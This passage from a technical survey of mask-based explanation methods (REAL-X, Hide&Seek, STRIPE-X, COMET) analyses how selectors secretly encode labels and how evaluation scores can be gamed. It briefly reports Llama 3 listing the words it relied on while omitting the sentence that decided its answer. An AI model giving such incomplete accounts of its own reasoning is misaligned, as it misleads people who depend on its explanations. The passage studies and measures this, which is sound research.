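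Ganjdanesh, Gao and Huang, in *Interpretations Steered Network Pruning via Amortized Inferred Saliency Maps*, match the shape too. They wanted explanations of an existing classifier to guide them in shrinking it, and found that REAL-X selected incoherent scatters of pixels on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to REAL-X choosing each pixel independently, although neighbouring pixels usually belong together. Their selector outputs only three numbers, the two coordinates of a centre and a width σ. A pixel at distance d from the centre is visible with probability

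exp(−d² / 2σ²).

On an image 224 pixels wide, a mask with a width σ of 20 pixels shows the pixel at its centre with probability 1, a pixel 20 away with probability 0.61, and a pixel 40 away with probability 0.14. The expected visible area is 2πσ² ≈ 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image. The predictor trains on random masks of the same form, centred anywhere in the image, with widths between 0 and 448. About one in 22 of these masks has a width of 20 or less, so the predictor regularly trains on small regions.

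Vandenhirtz and Vogt call this method RB-AEM. It can show only one blob per image, which Ganjdanesh and colleagues justify by assuming that a single object usually determines the class. That would be a poor assumption for a scan with two tumours. Their example masks mostly cover the main object, but they measured the shrunken classifiers and did not test the masks for encoding.

### Joint training with random replacements

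Hide&Seek tries to prevent encoding while still training the selector and predictor together. A mask can serve as a code only if the predictor can tell which parts are hidden, so Ellinson and colleagues replace hidden values with random draws from the data instead of a constant.

They illustrate the problem with a café's profit. Below 20°C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and from 20°C upwards it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. They call temperature a switch feature because only the side of the threshold it falls on matters. If hidden features are replaced with a constant value, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a blank means "warm". The prediction is just as good, but the explanation omits temperature on those days.

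Ellinson and colleagues prove that this trick always gives a lower loss than showing the switch every time. The selector can hide the switch for any one range of its values, including the most common one. If 70% of days are warm, the selector can wrongly leave out the temperature on at least 70% of days. Unlike the second lemma of Jethani and colleagues, this result does not require the branches to use different sets of features, and it also applies to numerical outputs such as profit.

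The bound describes what a model could do, but a trained model may not learn to do it. The bound is also not a maximum. In the café example, the visible sales figures already reveal whether the day was warm, so the selector could hide the temperature every day.

The bound is 50% on three artificial tables where the switch was equally likely to be on either side of its threshold. INVASE identified the switch as important in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%, while the medians for Hide&Seek and REAL-X were 100%. In separate runs with slightly correlated columns, INVASE identified it in only 6% of rows, so a model can do much worse than the bound. Hide&Seek stayed above 99% even when every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.9.

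Results on real data were less consistent. Ellinson and colleagues took credit card records, whose columns are highly correlated, and generated artificial labels so that they knew which columns mattered. On the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek's F1 was 71 to 81, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE and 52 to 66 for REAL-X. On one task without a switch, Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE scored 100.

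The evidence from images is limited to handwritten 3s and 8s. For each digit, Ellinson and colleagues added up the importance scores in windows of 3 by 3 pixels and displayed the four highest-scoring windows. Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that an 8 has and a 3 lacks, whereas INVASE's windows varied less from image to image. They compared the windows by eye, and the windows summarize the scores rather than show the masked images that the predictor received. All the models were at least 99.1% accurate, but this does not rule out encoding. Scoring the masks with an evaluator would have been a better test.

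### Can the right replacements rule out encoding?

Ellinson and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that leakage is impossible if the mask is binary and the predictor cannot detect the replacements. The predictor cannot detect them because they come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones.

The argument assumes a fixed set of visible features, but a selector uses the whole image to choose that set. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection leaks nothing if and only if its probability depends only on the selected values. If this condition does not hold, the claim can fail.

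Suppose the sky is bright in half of all duck photographs and half of all goose photographs, and dark in the rest. The selector always hides the bird and shows the sky only if it is bright behind a duck or dark behind a goose. Sky and bird are independent, so a replacement sky is bright half the time, and a replacement bird is a duck half the time.

| Photograph | Selector's choice | Sky that the predictor receives |
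|---|---|---|
| Duck, bright sky | Show | Bright |
| Duck, dark sky | Hide | Bright or dark, equally likely |
| Goose, bright sky | Hide | Bright or dark, equally likely |
| Goose, dark sky | Show | Dark |

A predictor that outputs "duck" whenever the sky is bright is right 75% of the time, although the sky is unrelated to the class in the original images. The masked images have exactly the same distribution as the originals: half have a bright sky, half contain a duck, and the two are independent. The predictor cannot distinguish a real sky from a replacement, but it still gets information about the label. With nine independent patches instead of one sky, a majority vote using the same rule would be right 95% of the time.

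Ellinson and colleagues recognise this problem in knockoffs, another way of generating replacements, where the guarantee fails because the selector's choice depends on the data. They do not apply the same objection to their own argument.

Random replacements still make encoding harder. The code in the example transmits only 0.19 bits, whereas with a grey fill the selector could transmit the full bit by showing the sky for every duck and hiding it for every goose. The code in the example would also offer little advantage in training if the penalty for showing the bird were small. But Hide&Seek draws the replacement for each feature separately, which produces static on a photograph. The predictor can use the static to locate the hidden area and read its position as a code. For photographs, training the predictor on random masks is the better-supported defence.

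REAL-X does not meet the condition either, because its selector sees the whole image. Oosterhuis and colleagues object that it improves the situation without addressing the underlying problem. Its predictor cannot learn a code, but its selector can still pick evidence to suit the answer. Suppose the sky is bright behind 55% of ducks and 45% of geese. The predictor correctly learns to output 0.55 for duck when it receives a bright sky. If the selector shows the sky only when it points to the right class, the model is right in those cases, which are 55% of the total, and guesses correctly in half of the others. Accuracy is then 77.5%, although the sky alone supports only 55%. Training rewards this only slightly, because raising the output for the right class from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.60, a gain that a moderate sparsity penalty would outweigh.

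To meet the condition, Oosterhuis and colleagues propose selecting features in steps. The selector starts with everything hidden. At each step, it uses only the visible features to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next. It cannot hide a feature again once it has revealed it. Values that stay hidden cannot influence the selection, because the selector never receives them as input. However, it has to make its first choice without any information about the image. In the duck photograph, it might have to reveal several squares of pond before it reached the bird, and those squares would remain part of the explanation.

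## Scoring a selector for encoding

The evaluator easily detected L2X's one-pixel masks, but a mask can also mix a code with real evidence. To judge such masks, we have to separate what the visible pixels reveal about the label from what the choice of pixels reveals. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses this distinction to define encoding.

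Let v be a set of regions and x_v the pixels in them. The indicator E_v is 1 if the selector chooses exactly v for an image, and 0 if it chooses anything else. A selector encodes if, for some of the masks it produces,

p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v).

The right-hand side is the probability of the class given the visible pixels. The left-hand side is also conditioned on the selector having chosen to show them.

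The sides differ only if the visible pixels leave some doubt about which mask the selector would choose, and the label is more or less likely when it chooses v than when it doesn't. A selector that always shows the centre of the photograph leaves no doubt, so it cannot encode. A selector that picks between two regions according to random noise in a hidden corner doesn't encode either, because the noise is unrelated to the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the second selector leaks because its choice reveals something about a hidden feature.

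### Three ways to encode

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier papers had described informally.

- **By position.** The selector shows the top left square for a duck and the top right square for a goose, whatever the squares contain.
- **By prediction.** The selector works out the class from the whole photograph, then shows the region that points most strongly to that class on its own. For a goose on a lawn, this might be a patch of grass. Grass alone is weak evidence for a goose, but this selector shows it only after recognising one.
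- **By control flow.** The selector hides the region that determines which other region matters. Puli and colleagues built images with a coloured area on the left and two animal pictures on the right. If the colour is blue, the label is the animal in the top picture, and if it is red, the animal in the bottom one. A selector that shows only the relevant animal hides the colour that determined its choice.

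### Three coins

A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding selector can reach its highest value. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough if we can search all selectors for the best score. But a limit on the mask's size often rules out the best selector, and we then have to compare the remaining ones.

Puli and colleagues test existing scores on an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The encoding selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and always hides c.

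Suppose the selector shows a = 1. Anyone who knows how the selector works can infer that c = 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Given the value of a alone, the probability is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because the label follows a half the time and otherwise follows b, which is unrelated to a.

The table compares this selector with three that do not encode. All values are in nats, and higher is better except in the last column.

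| The selector shows | ROAR | FRESH | EVAL-X | Encoding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that applies | 0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 | 0 |
| Only the coin that applies | 0.693 | −0.325 | −0.441 | 0.102 |
| Always a | 0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 | 0 |
| Always c | 0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |

### Why ROAR and FRESH fail both tests

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the pixels that a heat map ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and test images, and trains a new classifier on the altered images. A heat map is judged better if the new classifier is less accurate. Retraining lets the classifier adapt to the replaced pixels. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, an existing ImageNet classifier was 0.5% accurate, while a retrained one was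 63.5% accurate.

In the coin example, ROAR hides the coin that the encoding selector showed and retrains the classifier on c and the coin that doesn't apply. Together these give no information about the label, so the classifier does no better than chance, with a loss of 0.693. ROAR therefore gives the encoding selector the highest possible score, the same as the non-encoding selector that also shows c.

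ROAR can also give a good explanation a bad score. Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, but hiding the object leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained classifier can use the hole to get the right answer, so the explanation scores badly.

The shape of the mask also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species. The retrained classifier was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring a heat map adds no information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A selector that shows large connected regions could therefore score better than one that shows scattered pixels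 for reasons unrelated to encoding.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method for text that uses one model's importance scores to extract a few words, then trains a separate classifier on those words alone. Puli and colleagues instead describe FRESH as a test that predicts the label from the remaining words, and prove that this version fails for the same reason as ROAR. The original version also fails, because a classifier trained on the encoding selector's output receives one coin that matches the label 90% of the time. It scores −0.325, the same as it would with all three coins.

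### Why EVAL-X passes only the weak test

EVAL-X, the evaluator of Jethani and colleagues that trains on random masks, gives the label a probability of 0.7 when it receives a = 1. The encoding selector's coin matches the label 90% of the time, so its average score is

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.441.

If the selector always shows coin a, the coin matches the label 70% of the time, and the score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.611. Coin c alone gives no information about the label, so always showing it scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The encoding selector scores higher than both, so EVAL-X does not strongly detect encoding.

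EVAL-X does detect encoding weakly, in that an encoding selector cannot reach the highest score, which is −0.325 here. A selector reaches that score only if the values it shows predict the label as well as the whole input does. Because the selector computes its choice from the input, the choice then cannot add any information about the label. But a selector limited to one coin cannot reach −0.325, and Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding selector gets the best EVAL-X score possible under this limit. A tight limit on the mask can therefore make a selector encode even if its training rewards only a high evaluator score.

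These results use log-probabilities. Accuracy does not reveal the encoding here, because the evaluator predicts that the label equals the visible coin and is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three coins. Puli and colleagues found in simulations that accuracy and AUROC gave several encoding selectors the best possible score. The large drops in evaluator accuracy on MNIST were evidence of encoding, but a small drop would not have ruled it out.

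Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, had already exploited this weakness on film reviews. They first classified the whole review, then selected the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They counted encoding as detected only if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so this selection went undetected. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%. Someone with access to the evaluator could do better by finding a single word that made it output the desired class. Hsia and colleagues tested only text, but the same search would work on image regions.

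### Adding a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues measure encoding by how much the selector's choice reveals about the label once the visible values are known. This is a conditional mutual information, averaged over the masks that the selector produces:

φ = E I(E_v; Y | x_v).

In the coin example, suppose a = 1. The label is then 1 with probability 0.7, so its entropy is 0.611 nats. If we also learn that the selector chose a, the probability becomes 0.9 and the entropy 0.325. If we learn that it chose b, the probability becomes 0.5 and the entropy 0.693. Both choices are equally likely, so φ = 0.611 − (0.325 + 0.693)/2 ≈ 0.102. The other cases give the same value by symmetry. φ is zero for a selector that always shows the same coin.

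Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with heat maps, would not detect this code. The mask reveals only c, which helps predict the label only when combined with the value of the visible coin.

The full score, STRIPE-X, subtracts this measure from the evaluator's score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ.

With α = 20, the encoding selector scores −0.441 − 20 × 0.102 ≈ −2.48, far below the others. An α of 1 would be too small, because the encoding selector would score −0.543, which is still better than always showing a. It ranks below always showing c only when α is above about 2.5.

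A selector that doesn't encode scores at least −H(Y), the score for guessing from the class frequencies, which is −0.693 for two equally common classes. A score below −H(Y) therefore indicates encoding, even without other selectors for comparison. A score above −H(Y) doesn't rule out encoding, since α may be too small.

Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the combined score ranks any given non-encoding selector above any given encoding one, but the required α grows as φ shrinks. When the image fully determines which of two equally common classes is right, the proof covers α = 20 only if φ is above 0.693/20, or about 0.035 nats. Strong detection is also harsh, because it ranks a selector that always shows an empty corner above one that shows the duck's head and leaks a trace of extra information. Developers should therefore report EVAL-X and φ separately as well as the combined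 score.

### Estimating the two parts

The first part of STRIPE-X needs an evaluator, trained on random masks as before. The second part needs another network, which receives the visible part of an image, and sometimes the label, and estimates the probability that the selector would choose this mask. If the label changes the estimate, the selector's choice and the label are related. φ is the average size of this change, measured by KL divergence.

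When the visible coin is a = 1, the network should estimate a 50% chance that the selector chose a. If it also receives the label 1, the estimate should rise to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 64%, and for the label 0 it should fall to 0.5 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 17%. The KL divergences of these two estimates from the 50% estimate are 0.041 and 0.243. Weighting them by the label's probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.102 again.

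Another method uses a generative model to fill in the hidden part of the image in many ways for each label, then runs the selector on every completion to see how often it picks the same mask. This avoids training a new network for each selector, but it depends on the quality of the completions.

### Results on images

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on the images with a coloured area and two animals. Each image was 64 pixels wide and consisted of four squares, two coloured and two with a cat or dog. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 10,000. The last column gives the value of φ implied by their scores with α = 20.

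| Selector | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Encodes by position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.26 |
| Encodes by prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.04 |
| Encodes by control flow | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.02 |

The pattern is the same as with the coins. ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best non-encoding selector. EVAL-X ranks that selector first but scores two encoding selectors above the constant one. STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selectors last.

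The estimates of φ are low, though. If the networks recognised every animal, the control-flow selector would have a φ of about 0.22 nats, ten times the implied value. They evidently did not, because the first selector would then have an EVAL-X score of 0 instead of −0.34. With these estimates, the control-flow selector scores below −0.69 only if α is above about 12. Puli and colleagues chose α = 20 because it separated selectors they already knew to be encoding from ones that were not.

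They also trained REAL-X to select one of the four squares, and it made the same choice as the control-flow selector on every image. Training the predictor on random masks had prevented it from learning a code, but the selector still left out the colour because it could select only one square. With a larger limit, it could have included both the colour and the square it chose.

In the last experiment, Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge invented film reviews and list all the words it relied on. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, and a final sentence sometimes swapped the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 threshold.

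### Why photographs are harder

In the experiment with four squares, each selector used only a few masks, so every mask occurred in many training images. A selector that shows nine of 49 squares has about two billion possible masks. Most would occur once or never, so the second network could hardly learn how likely the selector is to choose a particular mask. With superpixels, two photographs almost never share a mask. Even for the short film reviews, Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common selections, which covered 81% of the data. They did not test STRIPE-X on a selector with many possible masks.

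The penalty also magnifies errors in estimating φ. With α = 20, overestimating φ by 0.02 nats lowers the score by 0.4, which is more than the gap between the best selector and the constant selector in the image experiment.

Errors in the evaluator can give a useless selection a perfect score. Puli and colleagues describe an example in which the label depends on two of four features and the other two are noise. A faulty evaluator outputs 1 whenever it receives only the first noise feature and 0 whenever it receives only the second. A selector that shows the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when the label is 0 gets an EVAL-X score of 0, the maximum. The penalty would still catch this selector if the second network were accurate, because φ would be 0.69 nats.

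### When the explainer is given the class

Many post-hoc methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, produce a separate heat map for each class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that using the heat map for the true class leaks the label in a different way. An explainer given the true label can leave out evidence against it, and the selected part then predicts the label better than the whole input does.

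Suppose a photograph justifies a 35% probability of "duck" and 65% of "goose", and all the evidence is in the bird's neck. If the true label is "goose", the explainer shows the neck and the evaluator outputs 0.65 for "goose". If the true label is "duck", the explainer shows a blank patch of sky and the evaluator outputs 0.5 for "duck". The average score is 0.35 ln 0.5 + 0.65 ln 0.65 ≈ −0.52, whereas the whole photograph scores −0.65.

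If a selector receives only the image, its mask is a function of the image, so the selected part cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. The selector can still encode and still mislead on individual images. If it selects evidence for the class it predicts, a prediction that deserves 50% confidence may appear to deserve 75%.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested this on CIFAR-10 with two versions of SHAP. Only the version that received the true label scored higher with some of the image hidden than with all of it visible. On photographs of the retina, a method that did not use the label also scored slightly higher than the whole image. Such a method could not do this with a perfect evaluator, so the excess gives a rough idea of the evaluator's error. The methods that used the label exceeded the whole-image score by more.

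The retina experiment also used a test set with different class frequencies from the full dataset. In the full dataset, 73.5% of the eyes were healthy, but the test set contained equal numbers of all five classes. An evaluator that received a blank image and correctly output the original class frequencies would score −2.49 on this test set, worse than the −1.61 for giving each class equal probability. Five of the ten methods, including REAL-X, had average scores below −1.61 when the class-specific methods explained the predicted class. The difference in class frequencies probably explains part of these low scores.

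### A procedure for testing a selector

The definition suggests a simpler check than STRIPE-X, which works even if every image has a different mask. It compares the evaluator with a classifier that is trained on the selector's masks and so can learn any code in them. In the coin example, that classifier scores −0.325 and the evaluator −0.441, a gap of 0.116 nats. With perfectly trained networks, the gap is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. Puli and colleagues did not test this check, so the procedure below includes controls.

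1. Freeze the selector and save its binary masks for all training and test images. Give it only the images, never the labels.
2. Train an evaluator on masks that are independent of the image. One way is to shuffle the selector's masks, so that each photograph gets a mask made for another one. This keeps the sizes and shapes realistic. Include some unmasked images too.
3. Use a test set with the same class frequencies as the training set. Record the average log-probability that the evaluator gives the true class, both for the selected regions and for whole images. If the selected regions score higher, either the evaluator is inaccurate or the selector has had access to the labels.
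4. Train a new classifier on the selector's masked images, with a constant fill so that it can recognise the mask. Subtract the evaluator's score from this classifier's score to get the gap.
5. Take one of the selector's masks, apply it to every image, and repeat step 4. A fixed mask cannot encode, so any gap comes from errors in the networks. Try several masks, and suspect encoding only if the selector's gap is clearly larger than these.
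6. Build a selector that encodes by position and one that encodes by control flow, and run the same steps on both. If the procedure misses them, a small gap for the real selector means little.
7. If the selector uses only a few different masks, estimate φ as well. Choose α so that STRIPE-X ranks the selectors from step 6 below the fixed masks.

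## When relevant regions are left out (incompleteness)

A mask can be free of encoding and still omit most of the evidence. Suppose a dog's head and body are each enough to identify it, and the selector always shows the head and hides the body. The predictor receives real evidence, but the mask is incomplete because the body would have identified the dog just as well.

### Why training favours one region out of several

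Suppose the head takes up 10% of the photograph and the body 25%. The predictor outputs 0.95 for dog if it receives either of them, and 0.97 if it receives both. With a sparsity weight λ of 0.5, the losses are:

| Selector shows | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Body | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Head and body | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Adding the body to the head costs 0.125 and saves only 0.02. Even a perfect prediction would save no more than 0.05. In general, if the predictor is well trained, adding a region B to a mask that already shows A pays only if

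I(Y; B | A) > λ × area(B).

The left side is the information B adds about the class once A is visible. The body may carry as much information as the head, but it is mostly the same information, so the left side is close to zero.

A smaller λ is a poor remedy. With λ below about 0.08, the selector in this example would keep the body, but it would also keep any patch of background that covers 5% of the image and lowers the cross-entropy by 0.004.

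Some images are so redundant that almost any small selection is enough to classify them. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for microscope slides of tissue cut into small tiles. One classifier distinguished two types of lung cancer with an AUROC of 0.974 from the whole slide, 0.969 from 32 random tiles, and 0.954 from 32 tiles chosen by a selector trained to find sufficient ones. If 32 random tiles are nearly enough, the remaining tiles must usually be enough as well, so a selection of this size leaves out most of the evidence.

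Classifiers can reach high confidence from even smaller selections. On breast cancer slides, Jung and colleagues ranked the tiles by the attention scores of two other classifiers. On the slides where these classifiers reached 90% confidence in the right class, they did so with about 1.1 tiles on average. All of the classifiers were frozen before the selector was trained, so joint training cannot explain why so few tiles were enough. Jung and colleagues also stress that tiles sufficient for the classifier are not necessarily sufficient for a diagnosis.

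### Minimal or complete masks

Vandenhirtz and Vogt consider incomplete masks acceptable because they want the smallest mask that supports the prediction. They call a perfect segmentation of the object "neither necessary nor desirable". In one example, the model confidently recognises a clock without seeing all of it. Their localisation score is the share of the mask that lies on the object, so a mask that shows only the clock's hands gets the maximum score.

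We can roughly estimate from their results how much of the object stays hidden. The objects in ImageNet-9 cover about 38.5% of the image on average. P2P's masks select 30% of the image, and 69% of that area is on the object. They therefore show object pixels amounting to about 21% of the image, which is a little over half of the object, and hide the rest. When P2P stops at 80% confidence instead of 99%, it shows less than a third of the object.

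A minimal mask suits someone who wants to check what a prediction was based on. If a binary mask selects only part of a clock, the predictor did not receive the rest, and adding it would only make the mask harder to check. But if a doctor uses the mask to find lesions, omitting one is a serious error. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting complete masks.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines the difference on brain scans with several haemorrhages. Explanations chosen for sufficiency marked one or two of the haemorrhages but never all of them. The paper deals with explanations of finished models, and defines both properties for a single image. Let f(x) be the model's output for the image, f_S(x) its average output when only the regions in S are kept and the rest is replaced at random, and f_∅ its average output when everything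 is replaced. With S^c for the hidden regions, the two gaps are

sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S(x)|, necessity gap = |f_{S^c}(x) − f_∅|.

A small necessity gap means that the hidden part leaves the model as uncertain as no image at all. This is the counterpart of completeness, except that it concerns the model's output instead of the true label. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 for "haemorrhage" if at least one is visible and 0.05 otherwise, and a scan contains two:

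| Mask shows | Output from visible part | Output from hidden part | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One haemorrhage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The sufficiency gap is the same for both masks, so the paper minimises a weighted sum, α times the first gap plus (1 − α) times the second. With α = 0.5, the mask with one haemorrhage scores 0.45 and the mask with both scores 0.

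The paper also bounds the size of a mask that is both sufficient and necessary. Under certain conditions, there is such a mask that is at least as large as both the smallest sufficient mask and the smallest necessary mask, but smaller than the sum of their sizes. If the two haemorrhages cover 3% and 5% of the scan, the smallest sufficient mask covers 3% and the smallest necessary mask covers 8%. The sufficient mask lies inside the necessary one, so the 8% mask has both properties.

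A good mask needs both sufficiency and a necessity gap of zero. If a diagnosis requires two signs together, hiding either one makes the rest of the image uninformative, so a mask that shows only one sign has no necessity gap. That mask is still not sufficient, because the diagnosis requires both signs.

Healthy scans are harder to explain under either aim. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition in which a part is sufficient only if every input that contains it has the same label. In text, such parts may not exist. For example, "great" supports a positive label, but "not great" contains it and is negative. Nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets examined in the paper contain such conflicts. Fixed-size images avoid the problem because no other image contains the whole image, so the whole image is always sufficient.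 This does not guarantee that a small mask will be sufficient.

Weinbauer and colleagues also show that a common test of sufficiency can be meaningless. The test deletes everything outside the selection and checks whether the label stays the same. If no deletion can change the label, even an empty selection passes. They prove this for structured data such as graphs, but a healthy scan is a similar case. Deleting tissue does not create a lesion, so a classifier that responds only to lesions outputs "healthy" whatever the mask shows. A doctor then has little to check in either the smallest sufficient mask, which is empty, or a complete one, which has to show every place where a lesion could have been.

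### A third network for the hidden part

To make a selector cover all the evidence, its training loss has to depend on what it hides. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, did this for text by adding a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. Training rewards the selector when the ordinary predictor succeeds and the complement predictor fails. If their cross-entropies are L_p and L_c, the selector's loss contains the term

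max(L_p − L_c + h, 0).

The term is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin h. Two more terms limit the number of selected words and the number of gaps between them. The selector cooperates with the predictor and competes with the complement predictor, and the method is known as a three-player game.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a review of a cloudy, yellow beer. Lei and colleagues' two-network model selected "yellow" and two isolated instances of "no". The full version of the three-player model selected "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

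Their main purpose was to prevent encoding. If the selector shows the first word for one class and the last word for the other, it leaves the real evidence among the hidden words, where the complement predictor can use it. Similarly, when the masked parts of an image are filled with a constant value, the hidden part has the same outline as the visible part, so a network trained on the hidden parts can also learn any code in the mask's position.

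Yu and colleagues prove that a selection with all the desired properties minimises the selector's loss. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the size limit may be too tight for any such selection to exist, and because the margin does not require the hidden part to be uninformative. With two equally common classes, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If L_p is 0.1 and h is 0.4, the penalty falls to zero once L_c reaches 0.5, when the hidden words still carry at least 0.19 nats of information about the label.

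### COMET

COMET, the model of Zhang and colleagues, brings this idea to photographs but freezes the third network. The selector is a small segmentation network, and the predictor and the third network, called the detector, are both ResNet-18s. Training has two stages:

1. The detector learns to classify whole images, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. For each image, the selector outputs a soft mask. The predictor classifies the visible part z, and the detector classifies the hidden part z′. The program updates the selector and the predictor together.

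The loss in the second stage is

L = L_P(z) − a · L_D(z′) + b · max(A − t, 0),

where L_P and L_D are the cross-entropies of the predictor and the detector, and A is the average mask value. Zhang and colleagues use a = 5, b = 100 and t = 0.1. The minus sign means that the selector lowers its loss by hiding too little for the detector to recognise. After training, the program no longer needs the detector.

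For the dog, suppose there are nine equally common classes, as in ImageNet-9. The detector outputs 0.9 for dog if it receives the body, and 1/9 for every class if it receives only background. The table gives the total loss for two sizes of dog:

| | Mask shows the head | Mask shows head and body |
|---|---|---|
| Small dog (head 4% of the image, body 10%) | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| Large dog (head 10%, body 25%) | −0.5 | 14.0 |

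For the small dog, the detector's term has the intended effect. Showing the body adds 4 nats of area penalty, but it raises the detector's cross-entropy from 0.1 to 2.2, which improves the selector's objective by more than 10 nats after multiplying by 5. For the large dog, showing the body adds 25 nats of area penalty, so showing only the head gives a better objective.

### The argument that COMET's masks are complete

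Zhang and colleagues prove that the best selector is both sufficient and complete. They assume that the predictor and the detector output the true class probabilities for whatever part of the image they receive. The predictor's average cross-entropy is then H(Y|Z), which cannot be below H(Y|X). The detector's is H(Y|Z′), which cannot be above H(Y). Leaving out the area penalty, the selector's loss therefore satisfies

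L ≥ H(Y|X) − a · H(Y).

The loss reaches this bound only if H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X) and H(Y|Z′) = H(Y), which are the definitions of sufficiency and completeness.

The algebra is correct, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that a detector trained only on whole images gives exact probabilities for images with large parts missing. Jain and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained this way often misclassify such images, apparently because they respond to the pattern of the holes. COMET's average-colour fill does not prevent this. A high detector loss can therefore mean that the evidence is gone, or only that the hidden part looks unfamiliar.

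The selector can exploit this because the detector's cross-entropy has no upper limit. With nine equally frequent classes, a detector with no evidence about the class has a loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, while one that gives the true class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. After multiplying by 5, removing all the evidence adds 11.0 nats to the selector's score, and misleading the detector adds 34.5. A selector can therefore score better by cutting holes that make the detector classify dogs as fish than by leaving out nothing relevant. The dog's body may still be plainly visible in the part left out, and a new classifier trained on such images could recognise it.

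Developers can therefore check the assumption by comparing the detector's average loss on the hidden parts with H(Y), which is 2.2 nats here. If the assumption held, the loss could not exceed H(Y). A higher loss means that the detector is confidently wrong and the proof no longer applies. Completeness is still not guaranteed when the loss is lower, because the average can combine images that the detector recognises with images that mislead it.

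Changing the loss can remove the reward for misleading the detector. Jung and colleagues penalise only the amount by which the true class's probability on the hidden tiles exceeds a tolerance β. Another option is to penalise the KL divergence between the class frequencies and the detector's output, which is zero only when the two match. The table compares the terms for nine equally frequent classes with β = 1/9. In the last row, one wrong class gets nearly all the probability.

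| Detector's probability for the true class | COMET | Jung and colleagues | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| 1/9 | −11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | −34.5 | 0 | 3.9 |

Only the KL divergence penalizes a confident error more than an uninformed prediction. None of these terms makes the detector accurate on masked images. That would require training it on randomly masked images, as Jethani and colleagues do with their evaluator. Zhang and colleagues do not test such a detector.

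Yu and colleagues avoid the unbounded term in another way, by replacing the cross-entropies in the selector's reward with accuracies, which are bounded. Their complement predictor also keeps learning, so a pattern that misleads it at first stops doing so once it has trained on enough examples.

### The area target

The proof also leaves out the area penalty, which can outweigh everything else in COMET's loss. With b = 100, each percentage point above the 10% target adds 1 nat to the loss. Removing all the evidence from the hidden part lowers the loss by at most 11 nats, if the detector is accurate. If the mask covers more than about 21% of the image, the penalty therefore exceeds any reduction from making the hidden part uninformative, and the larger mask usually lowers the predictor's own loss only slightly. The average object in ImageNet-9 covers almost twice that area.

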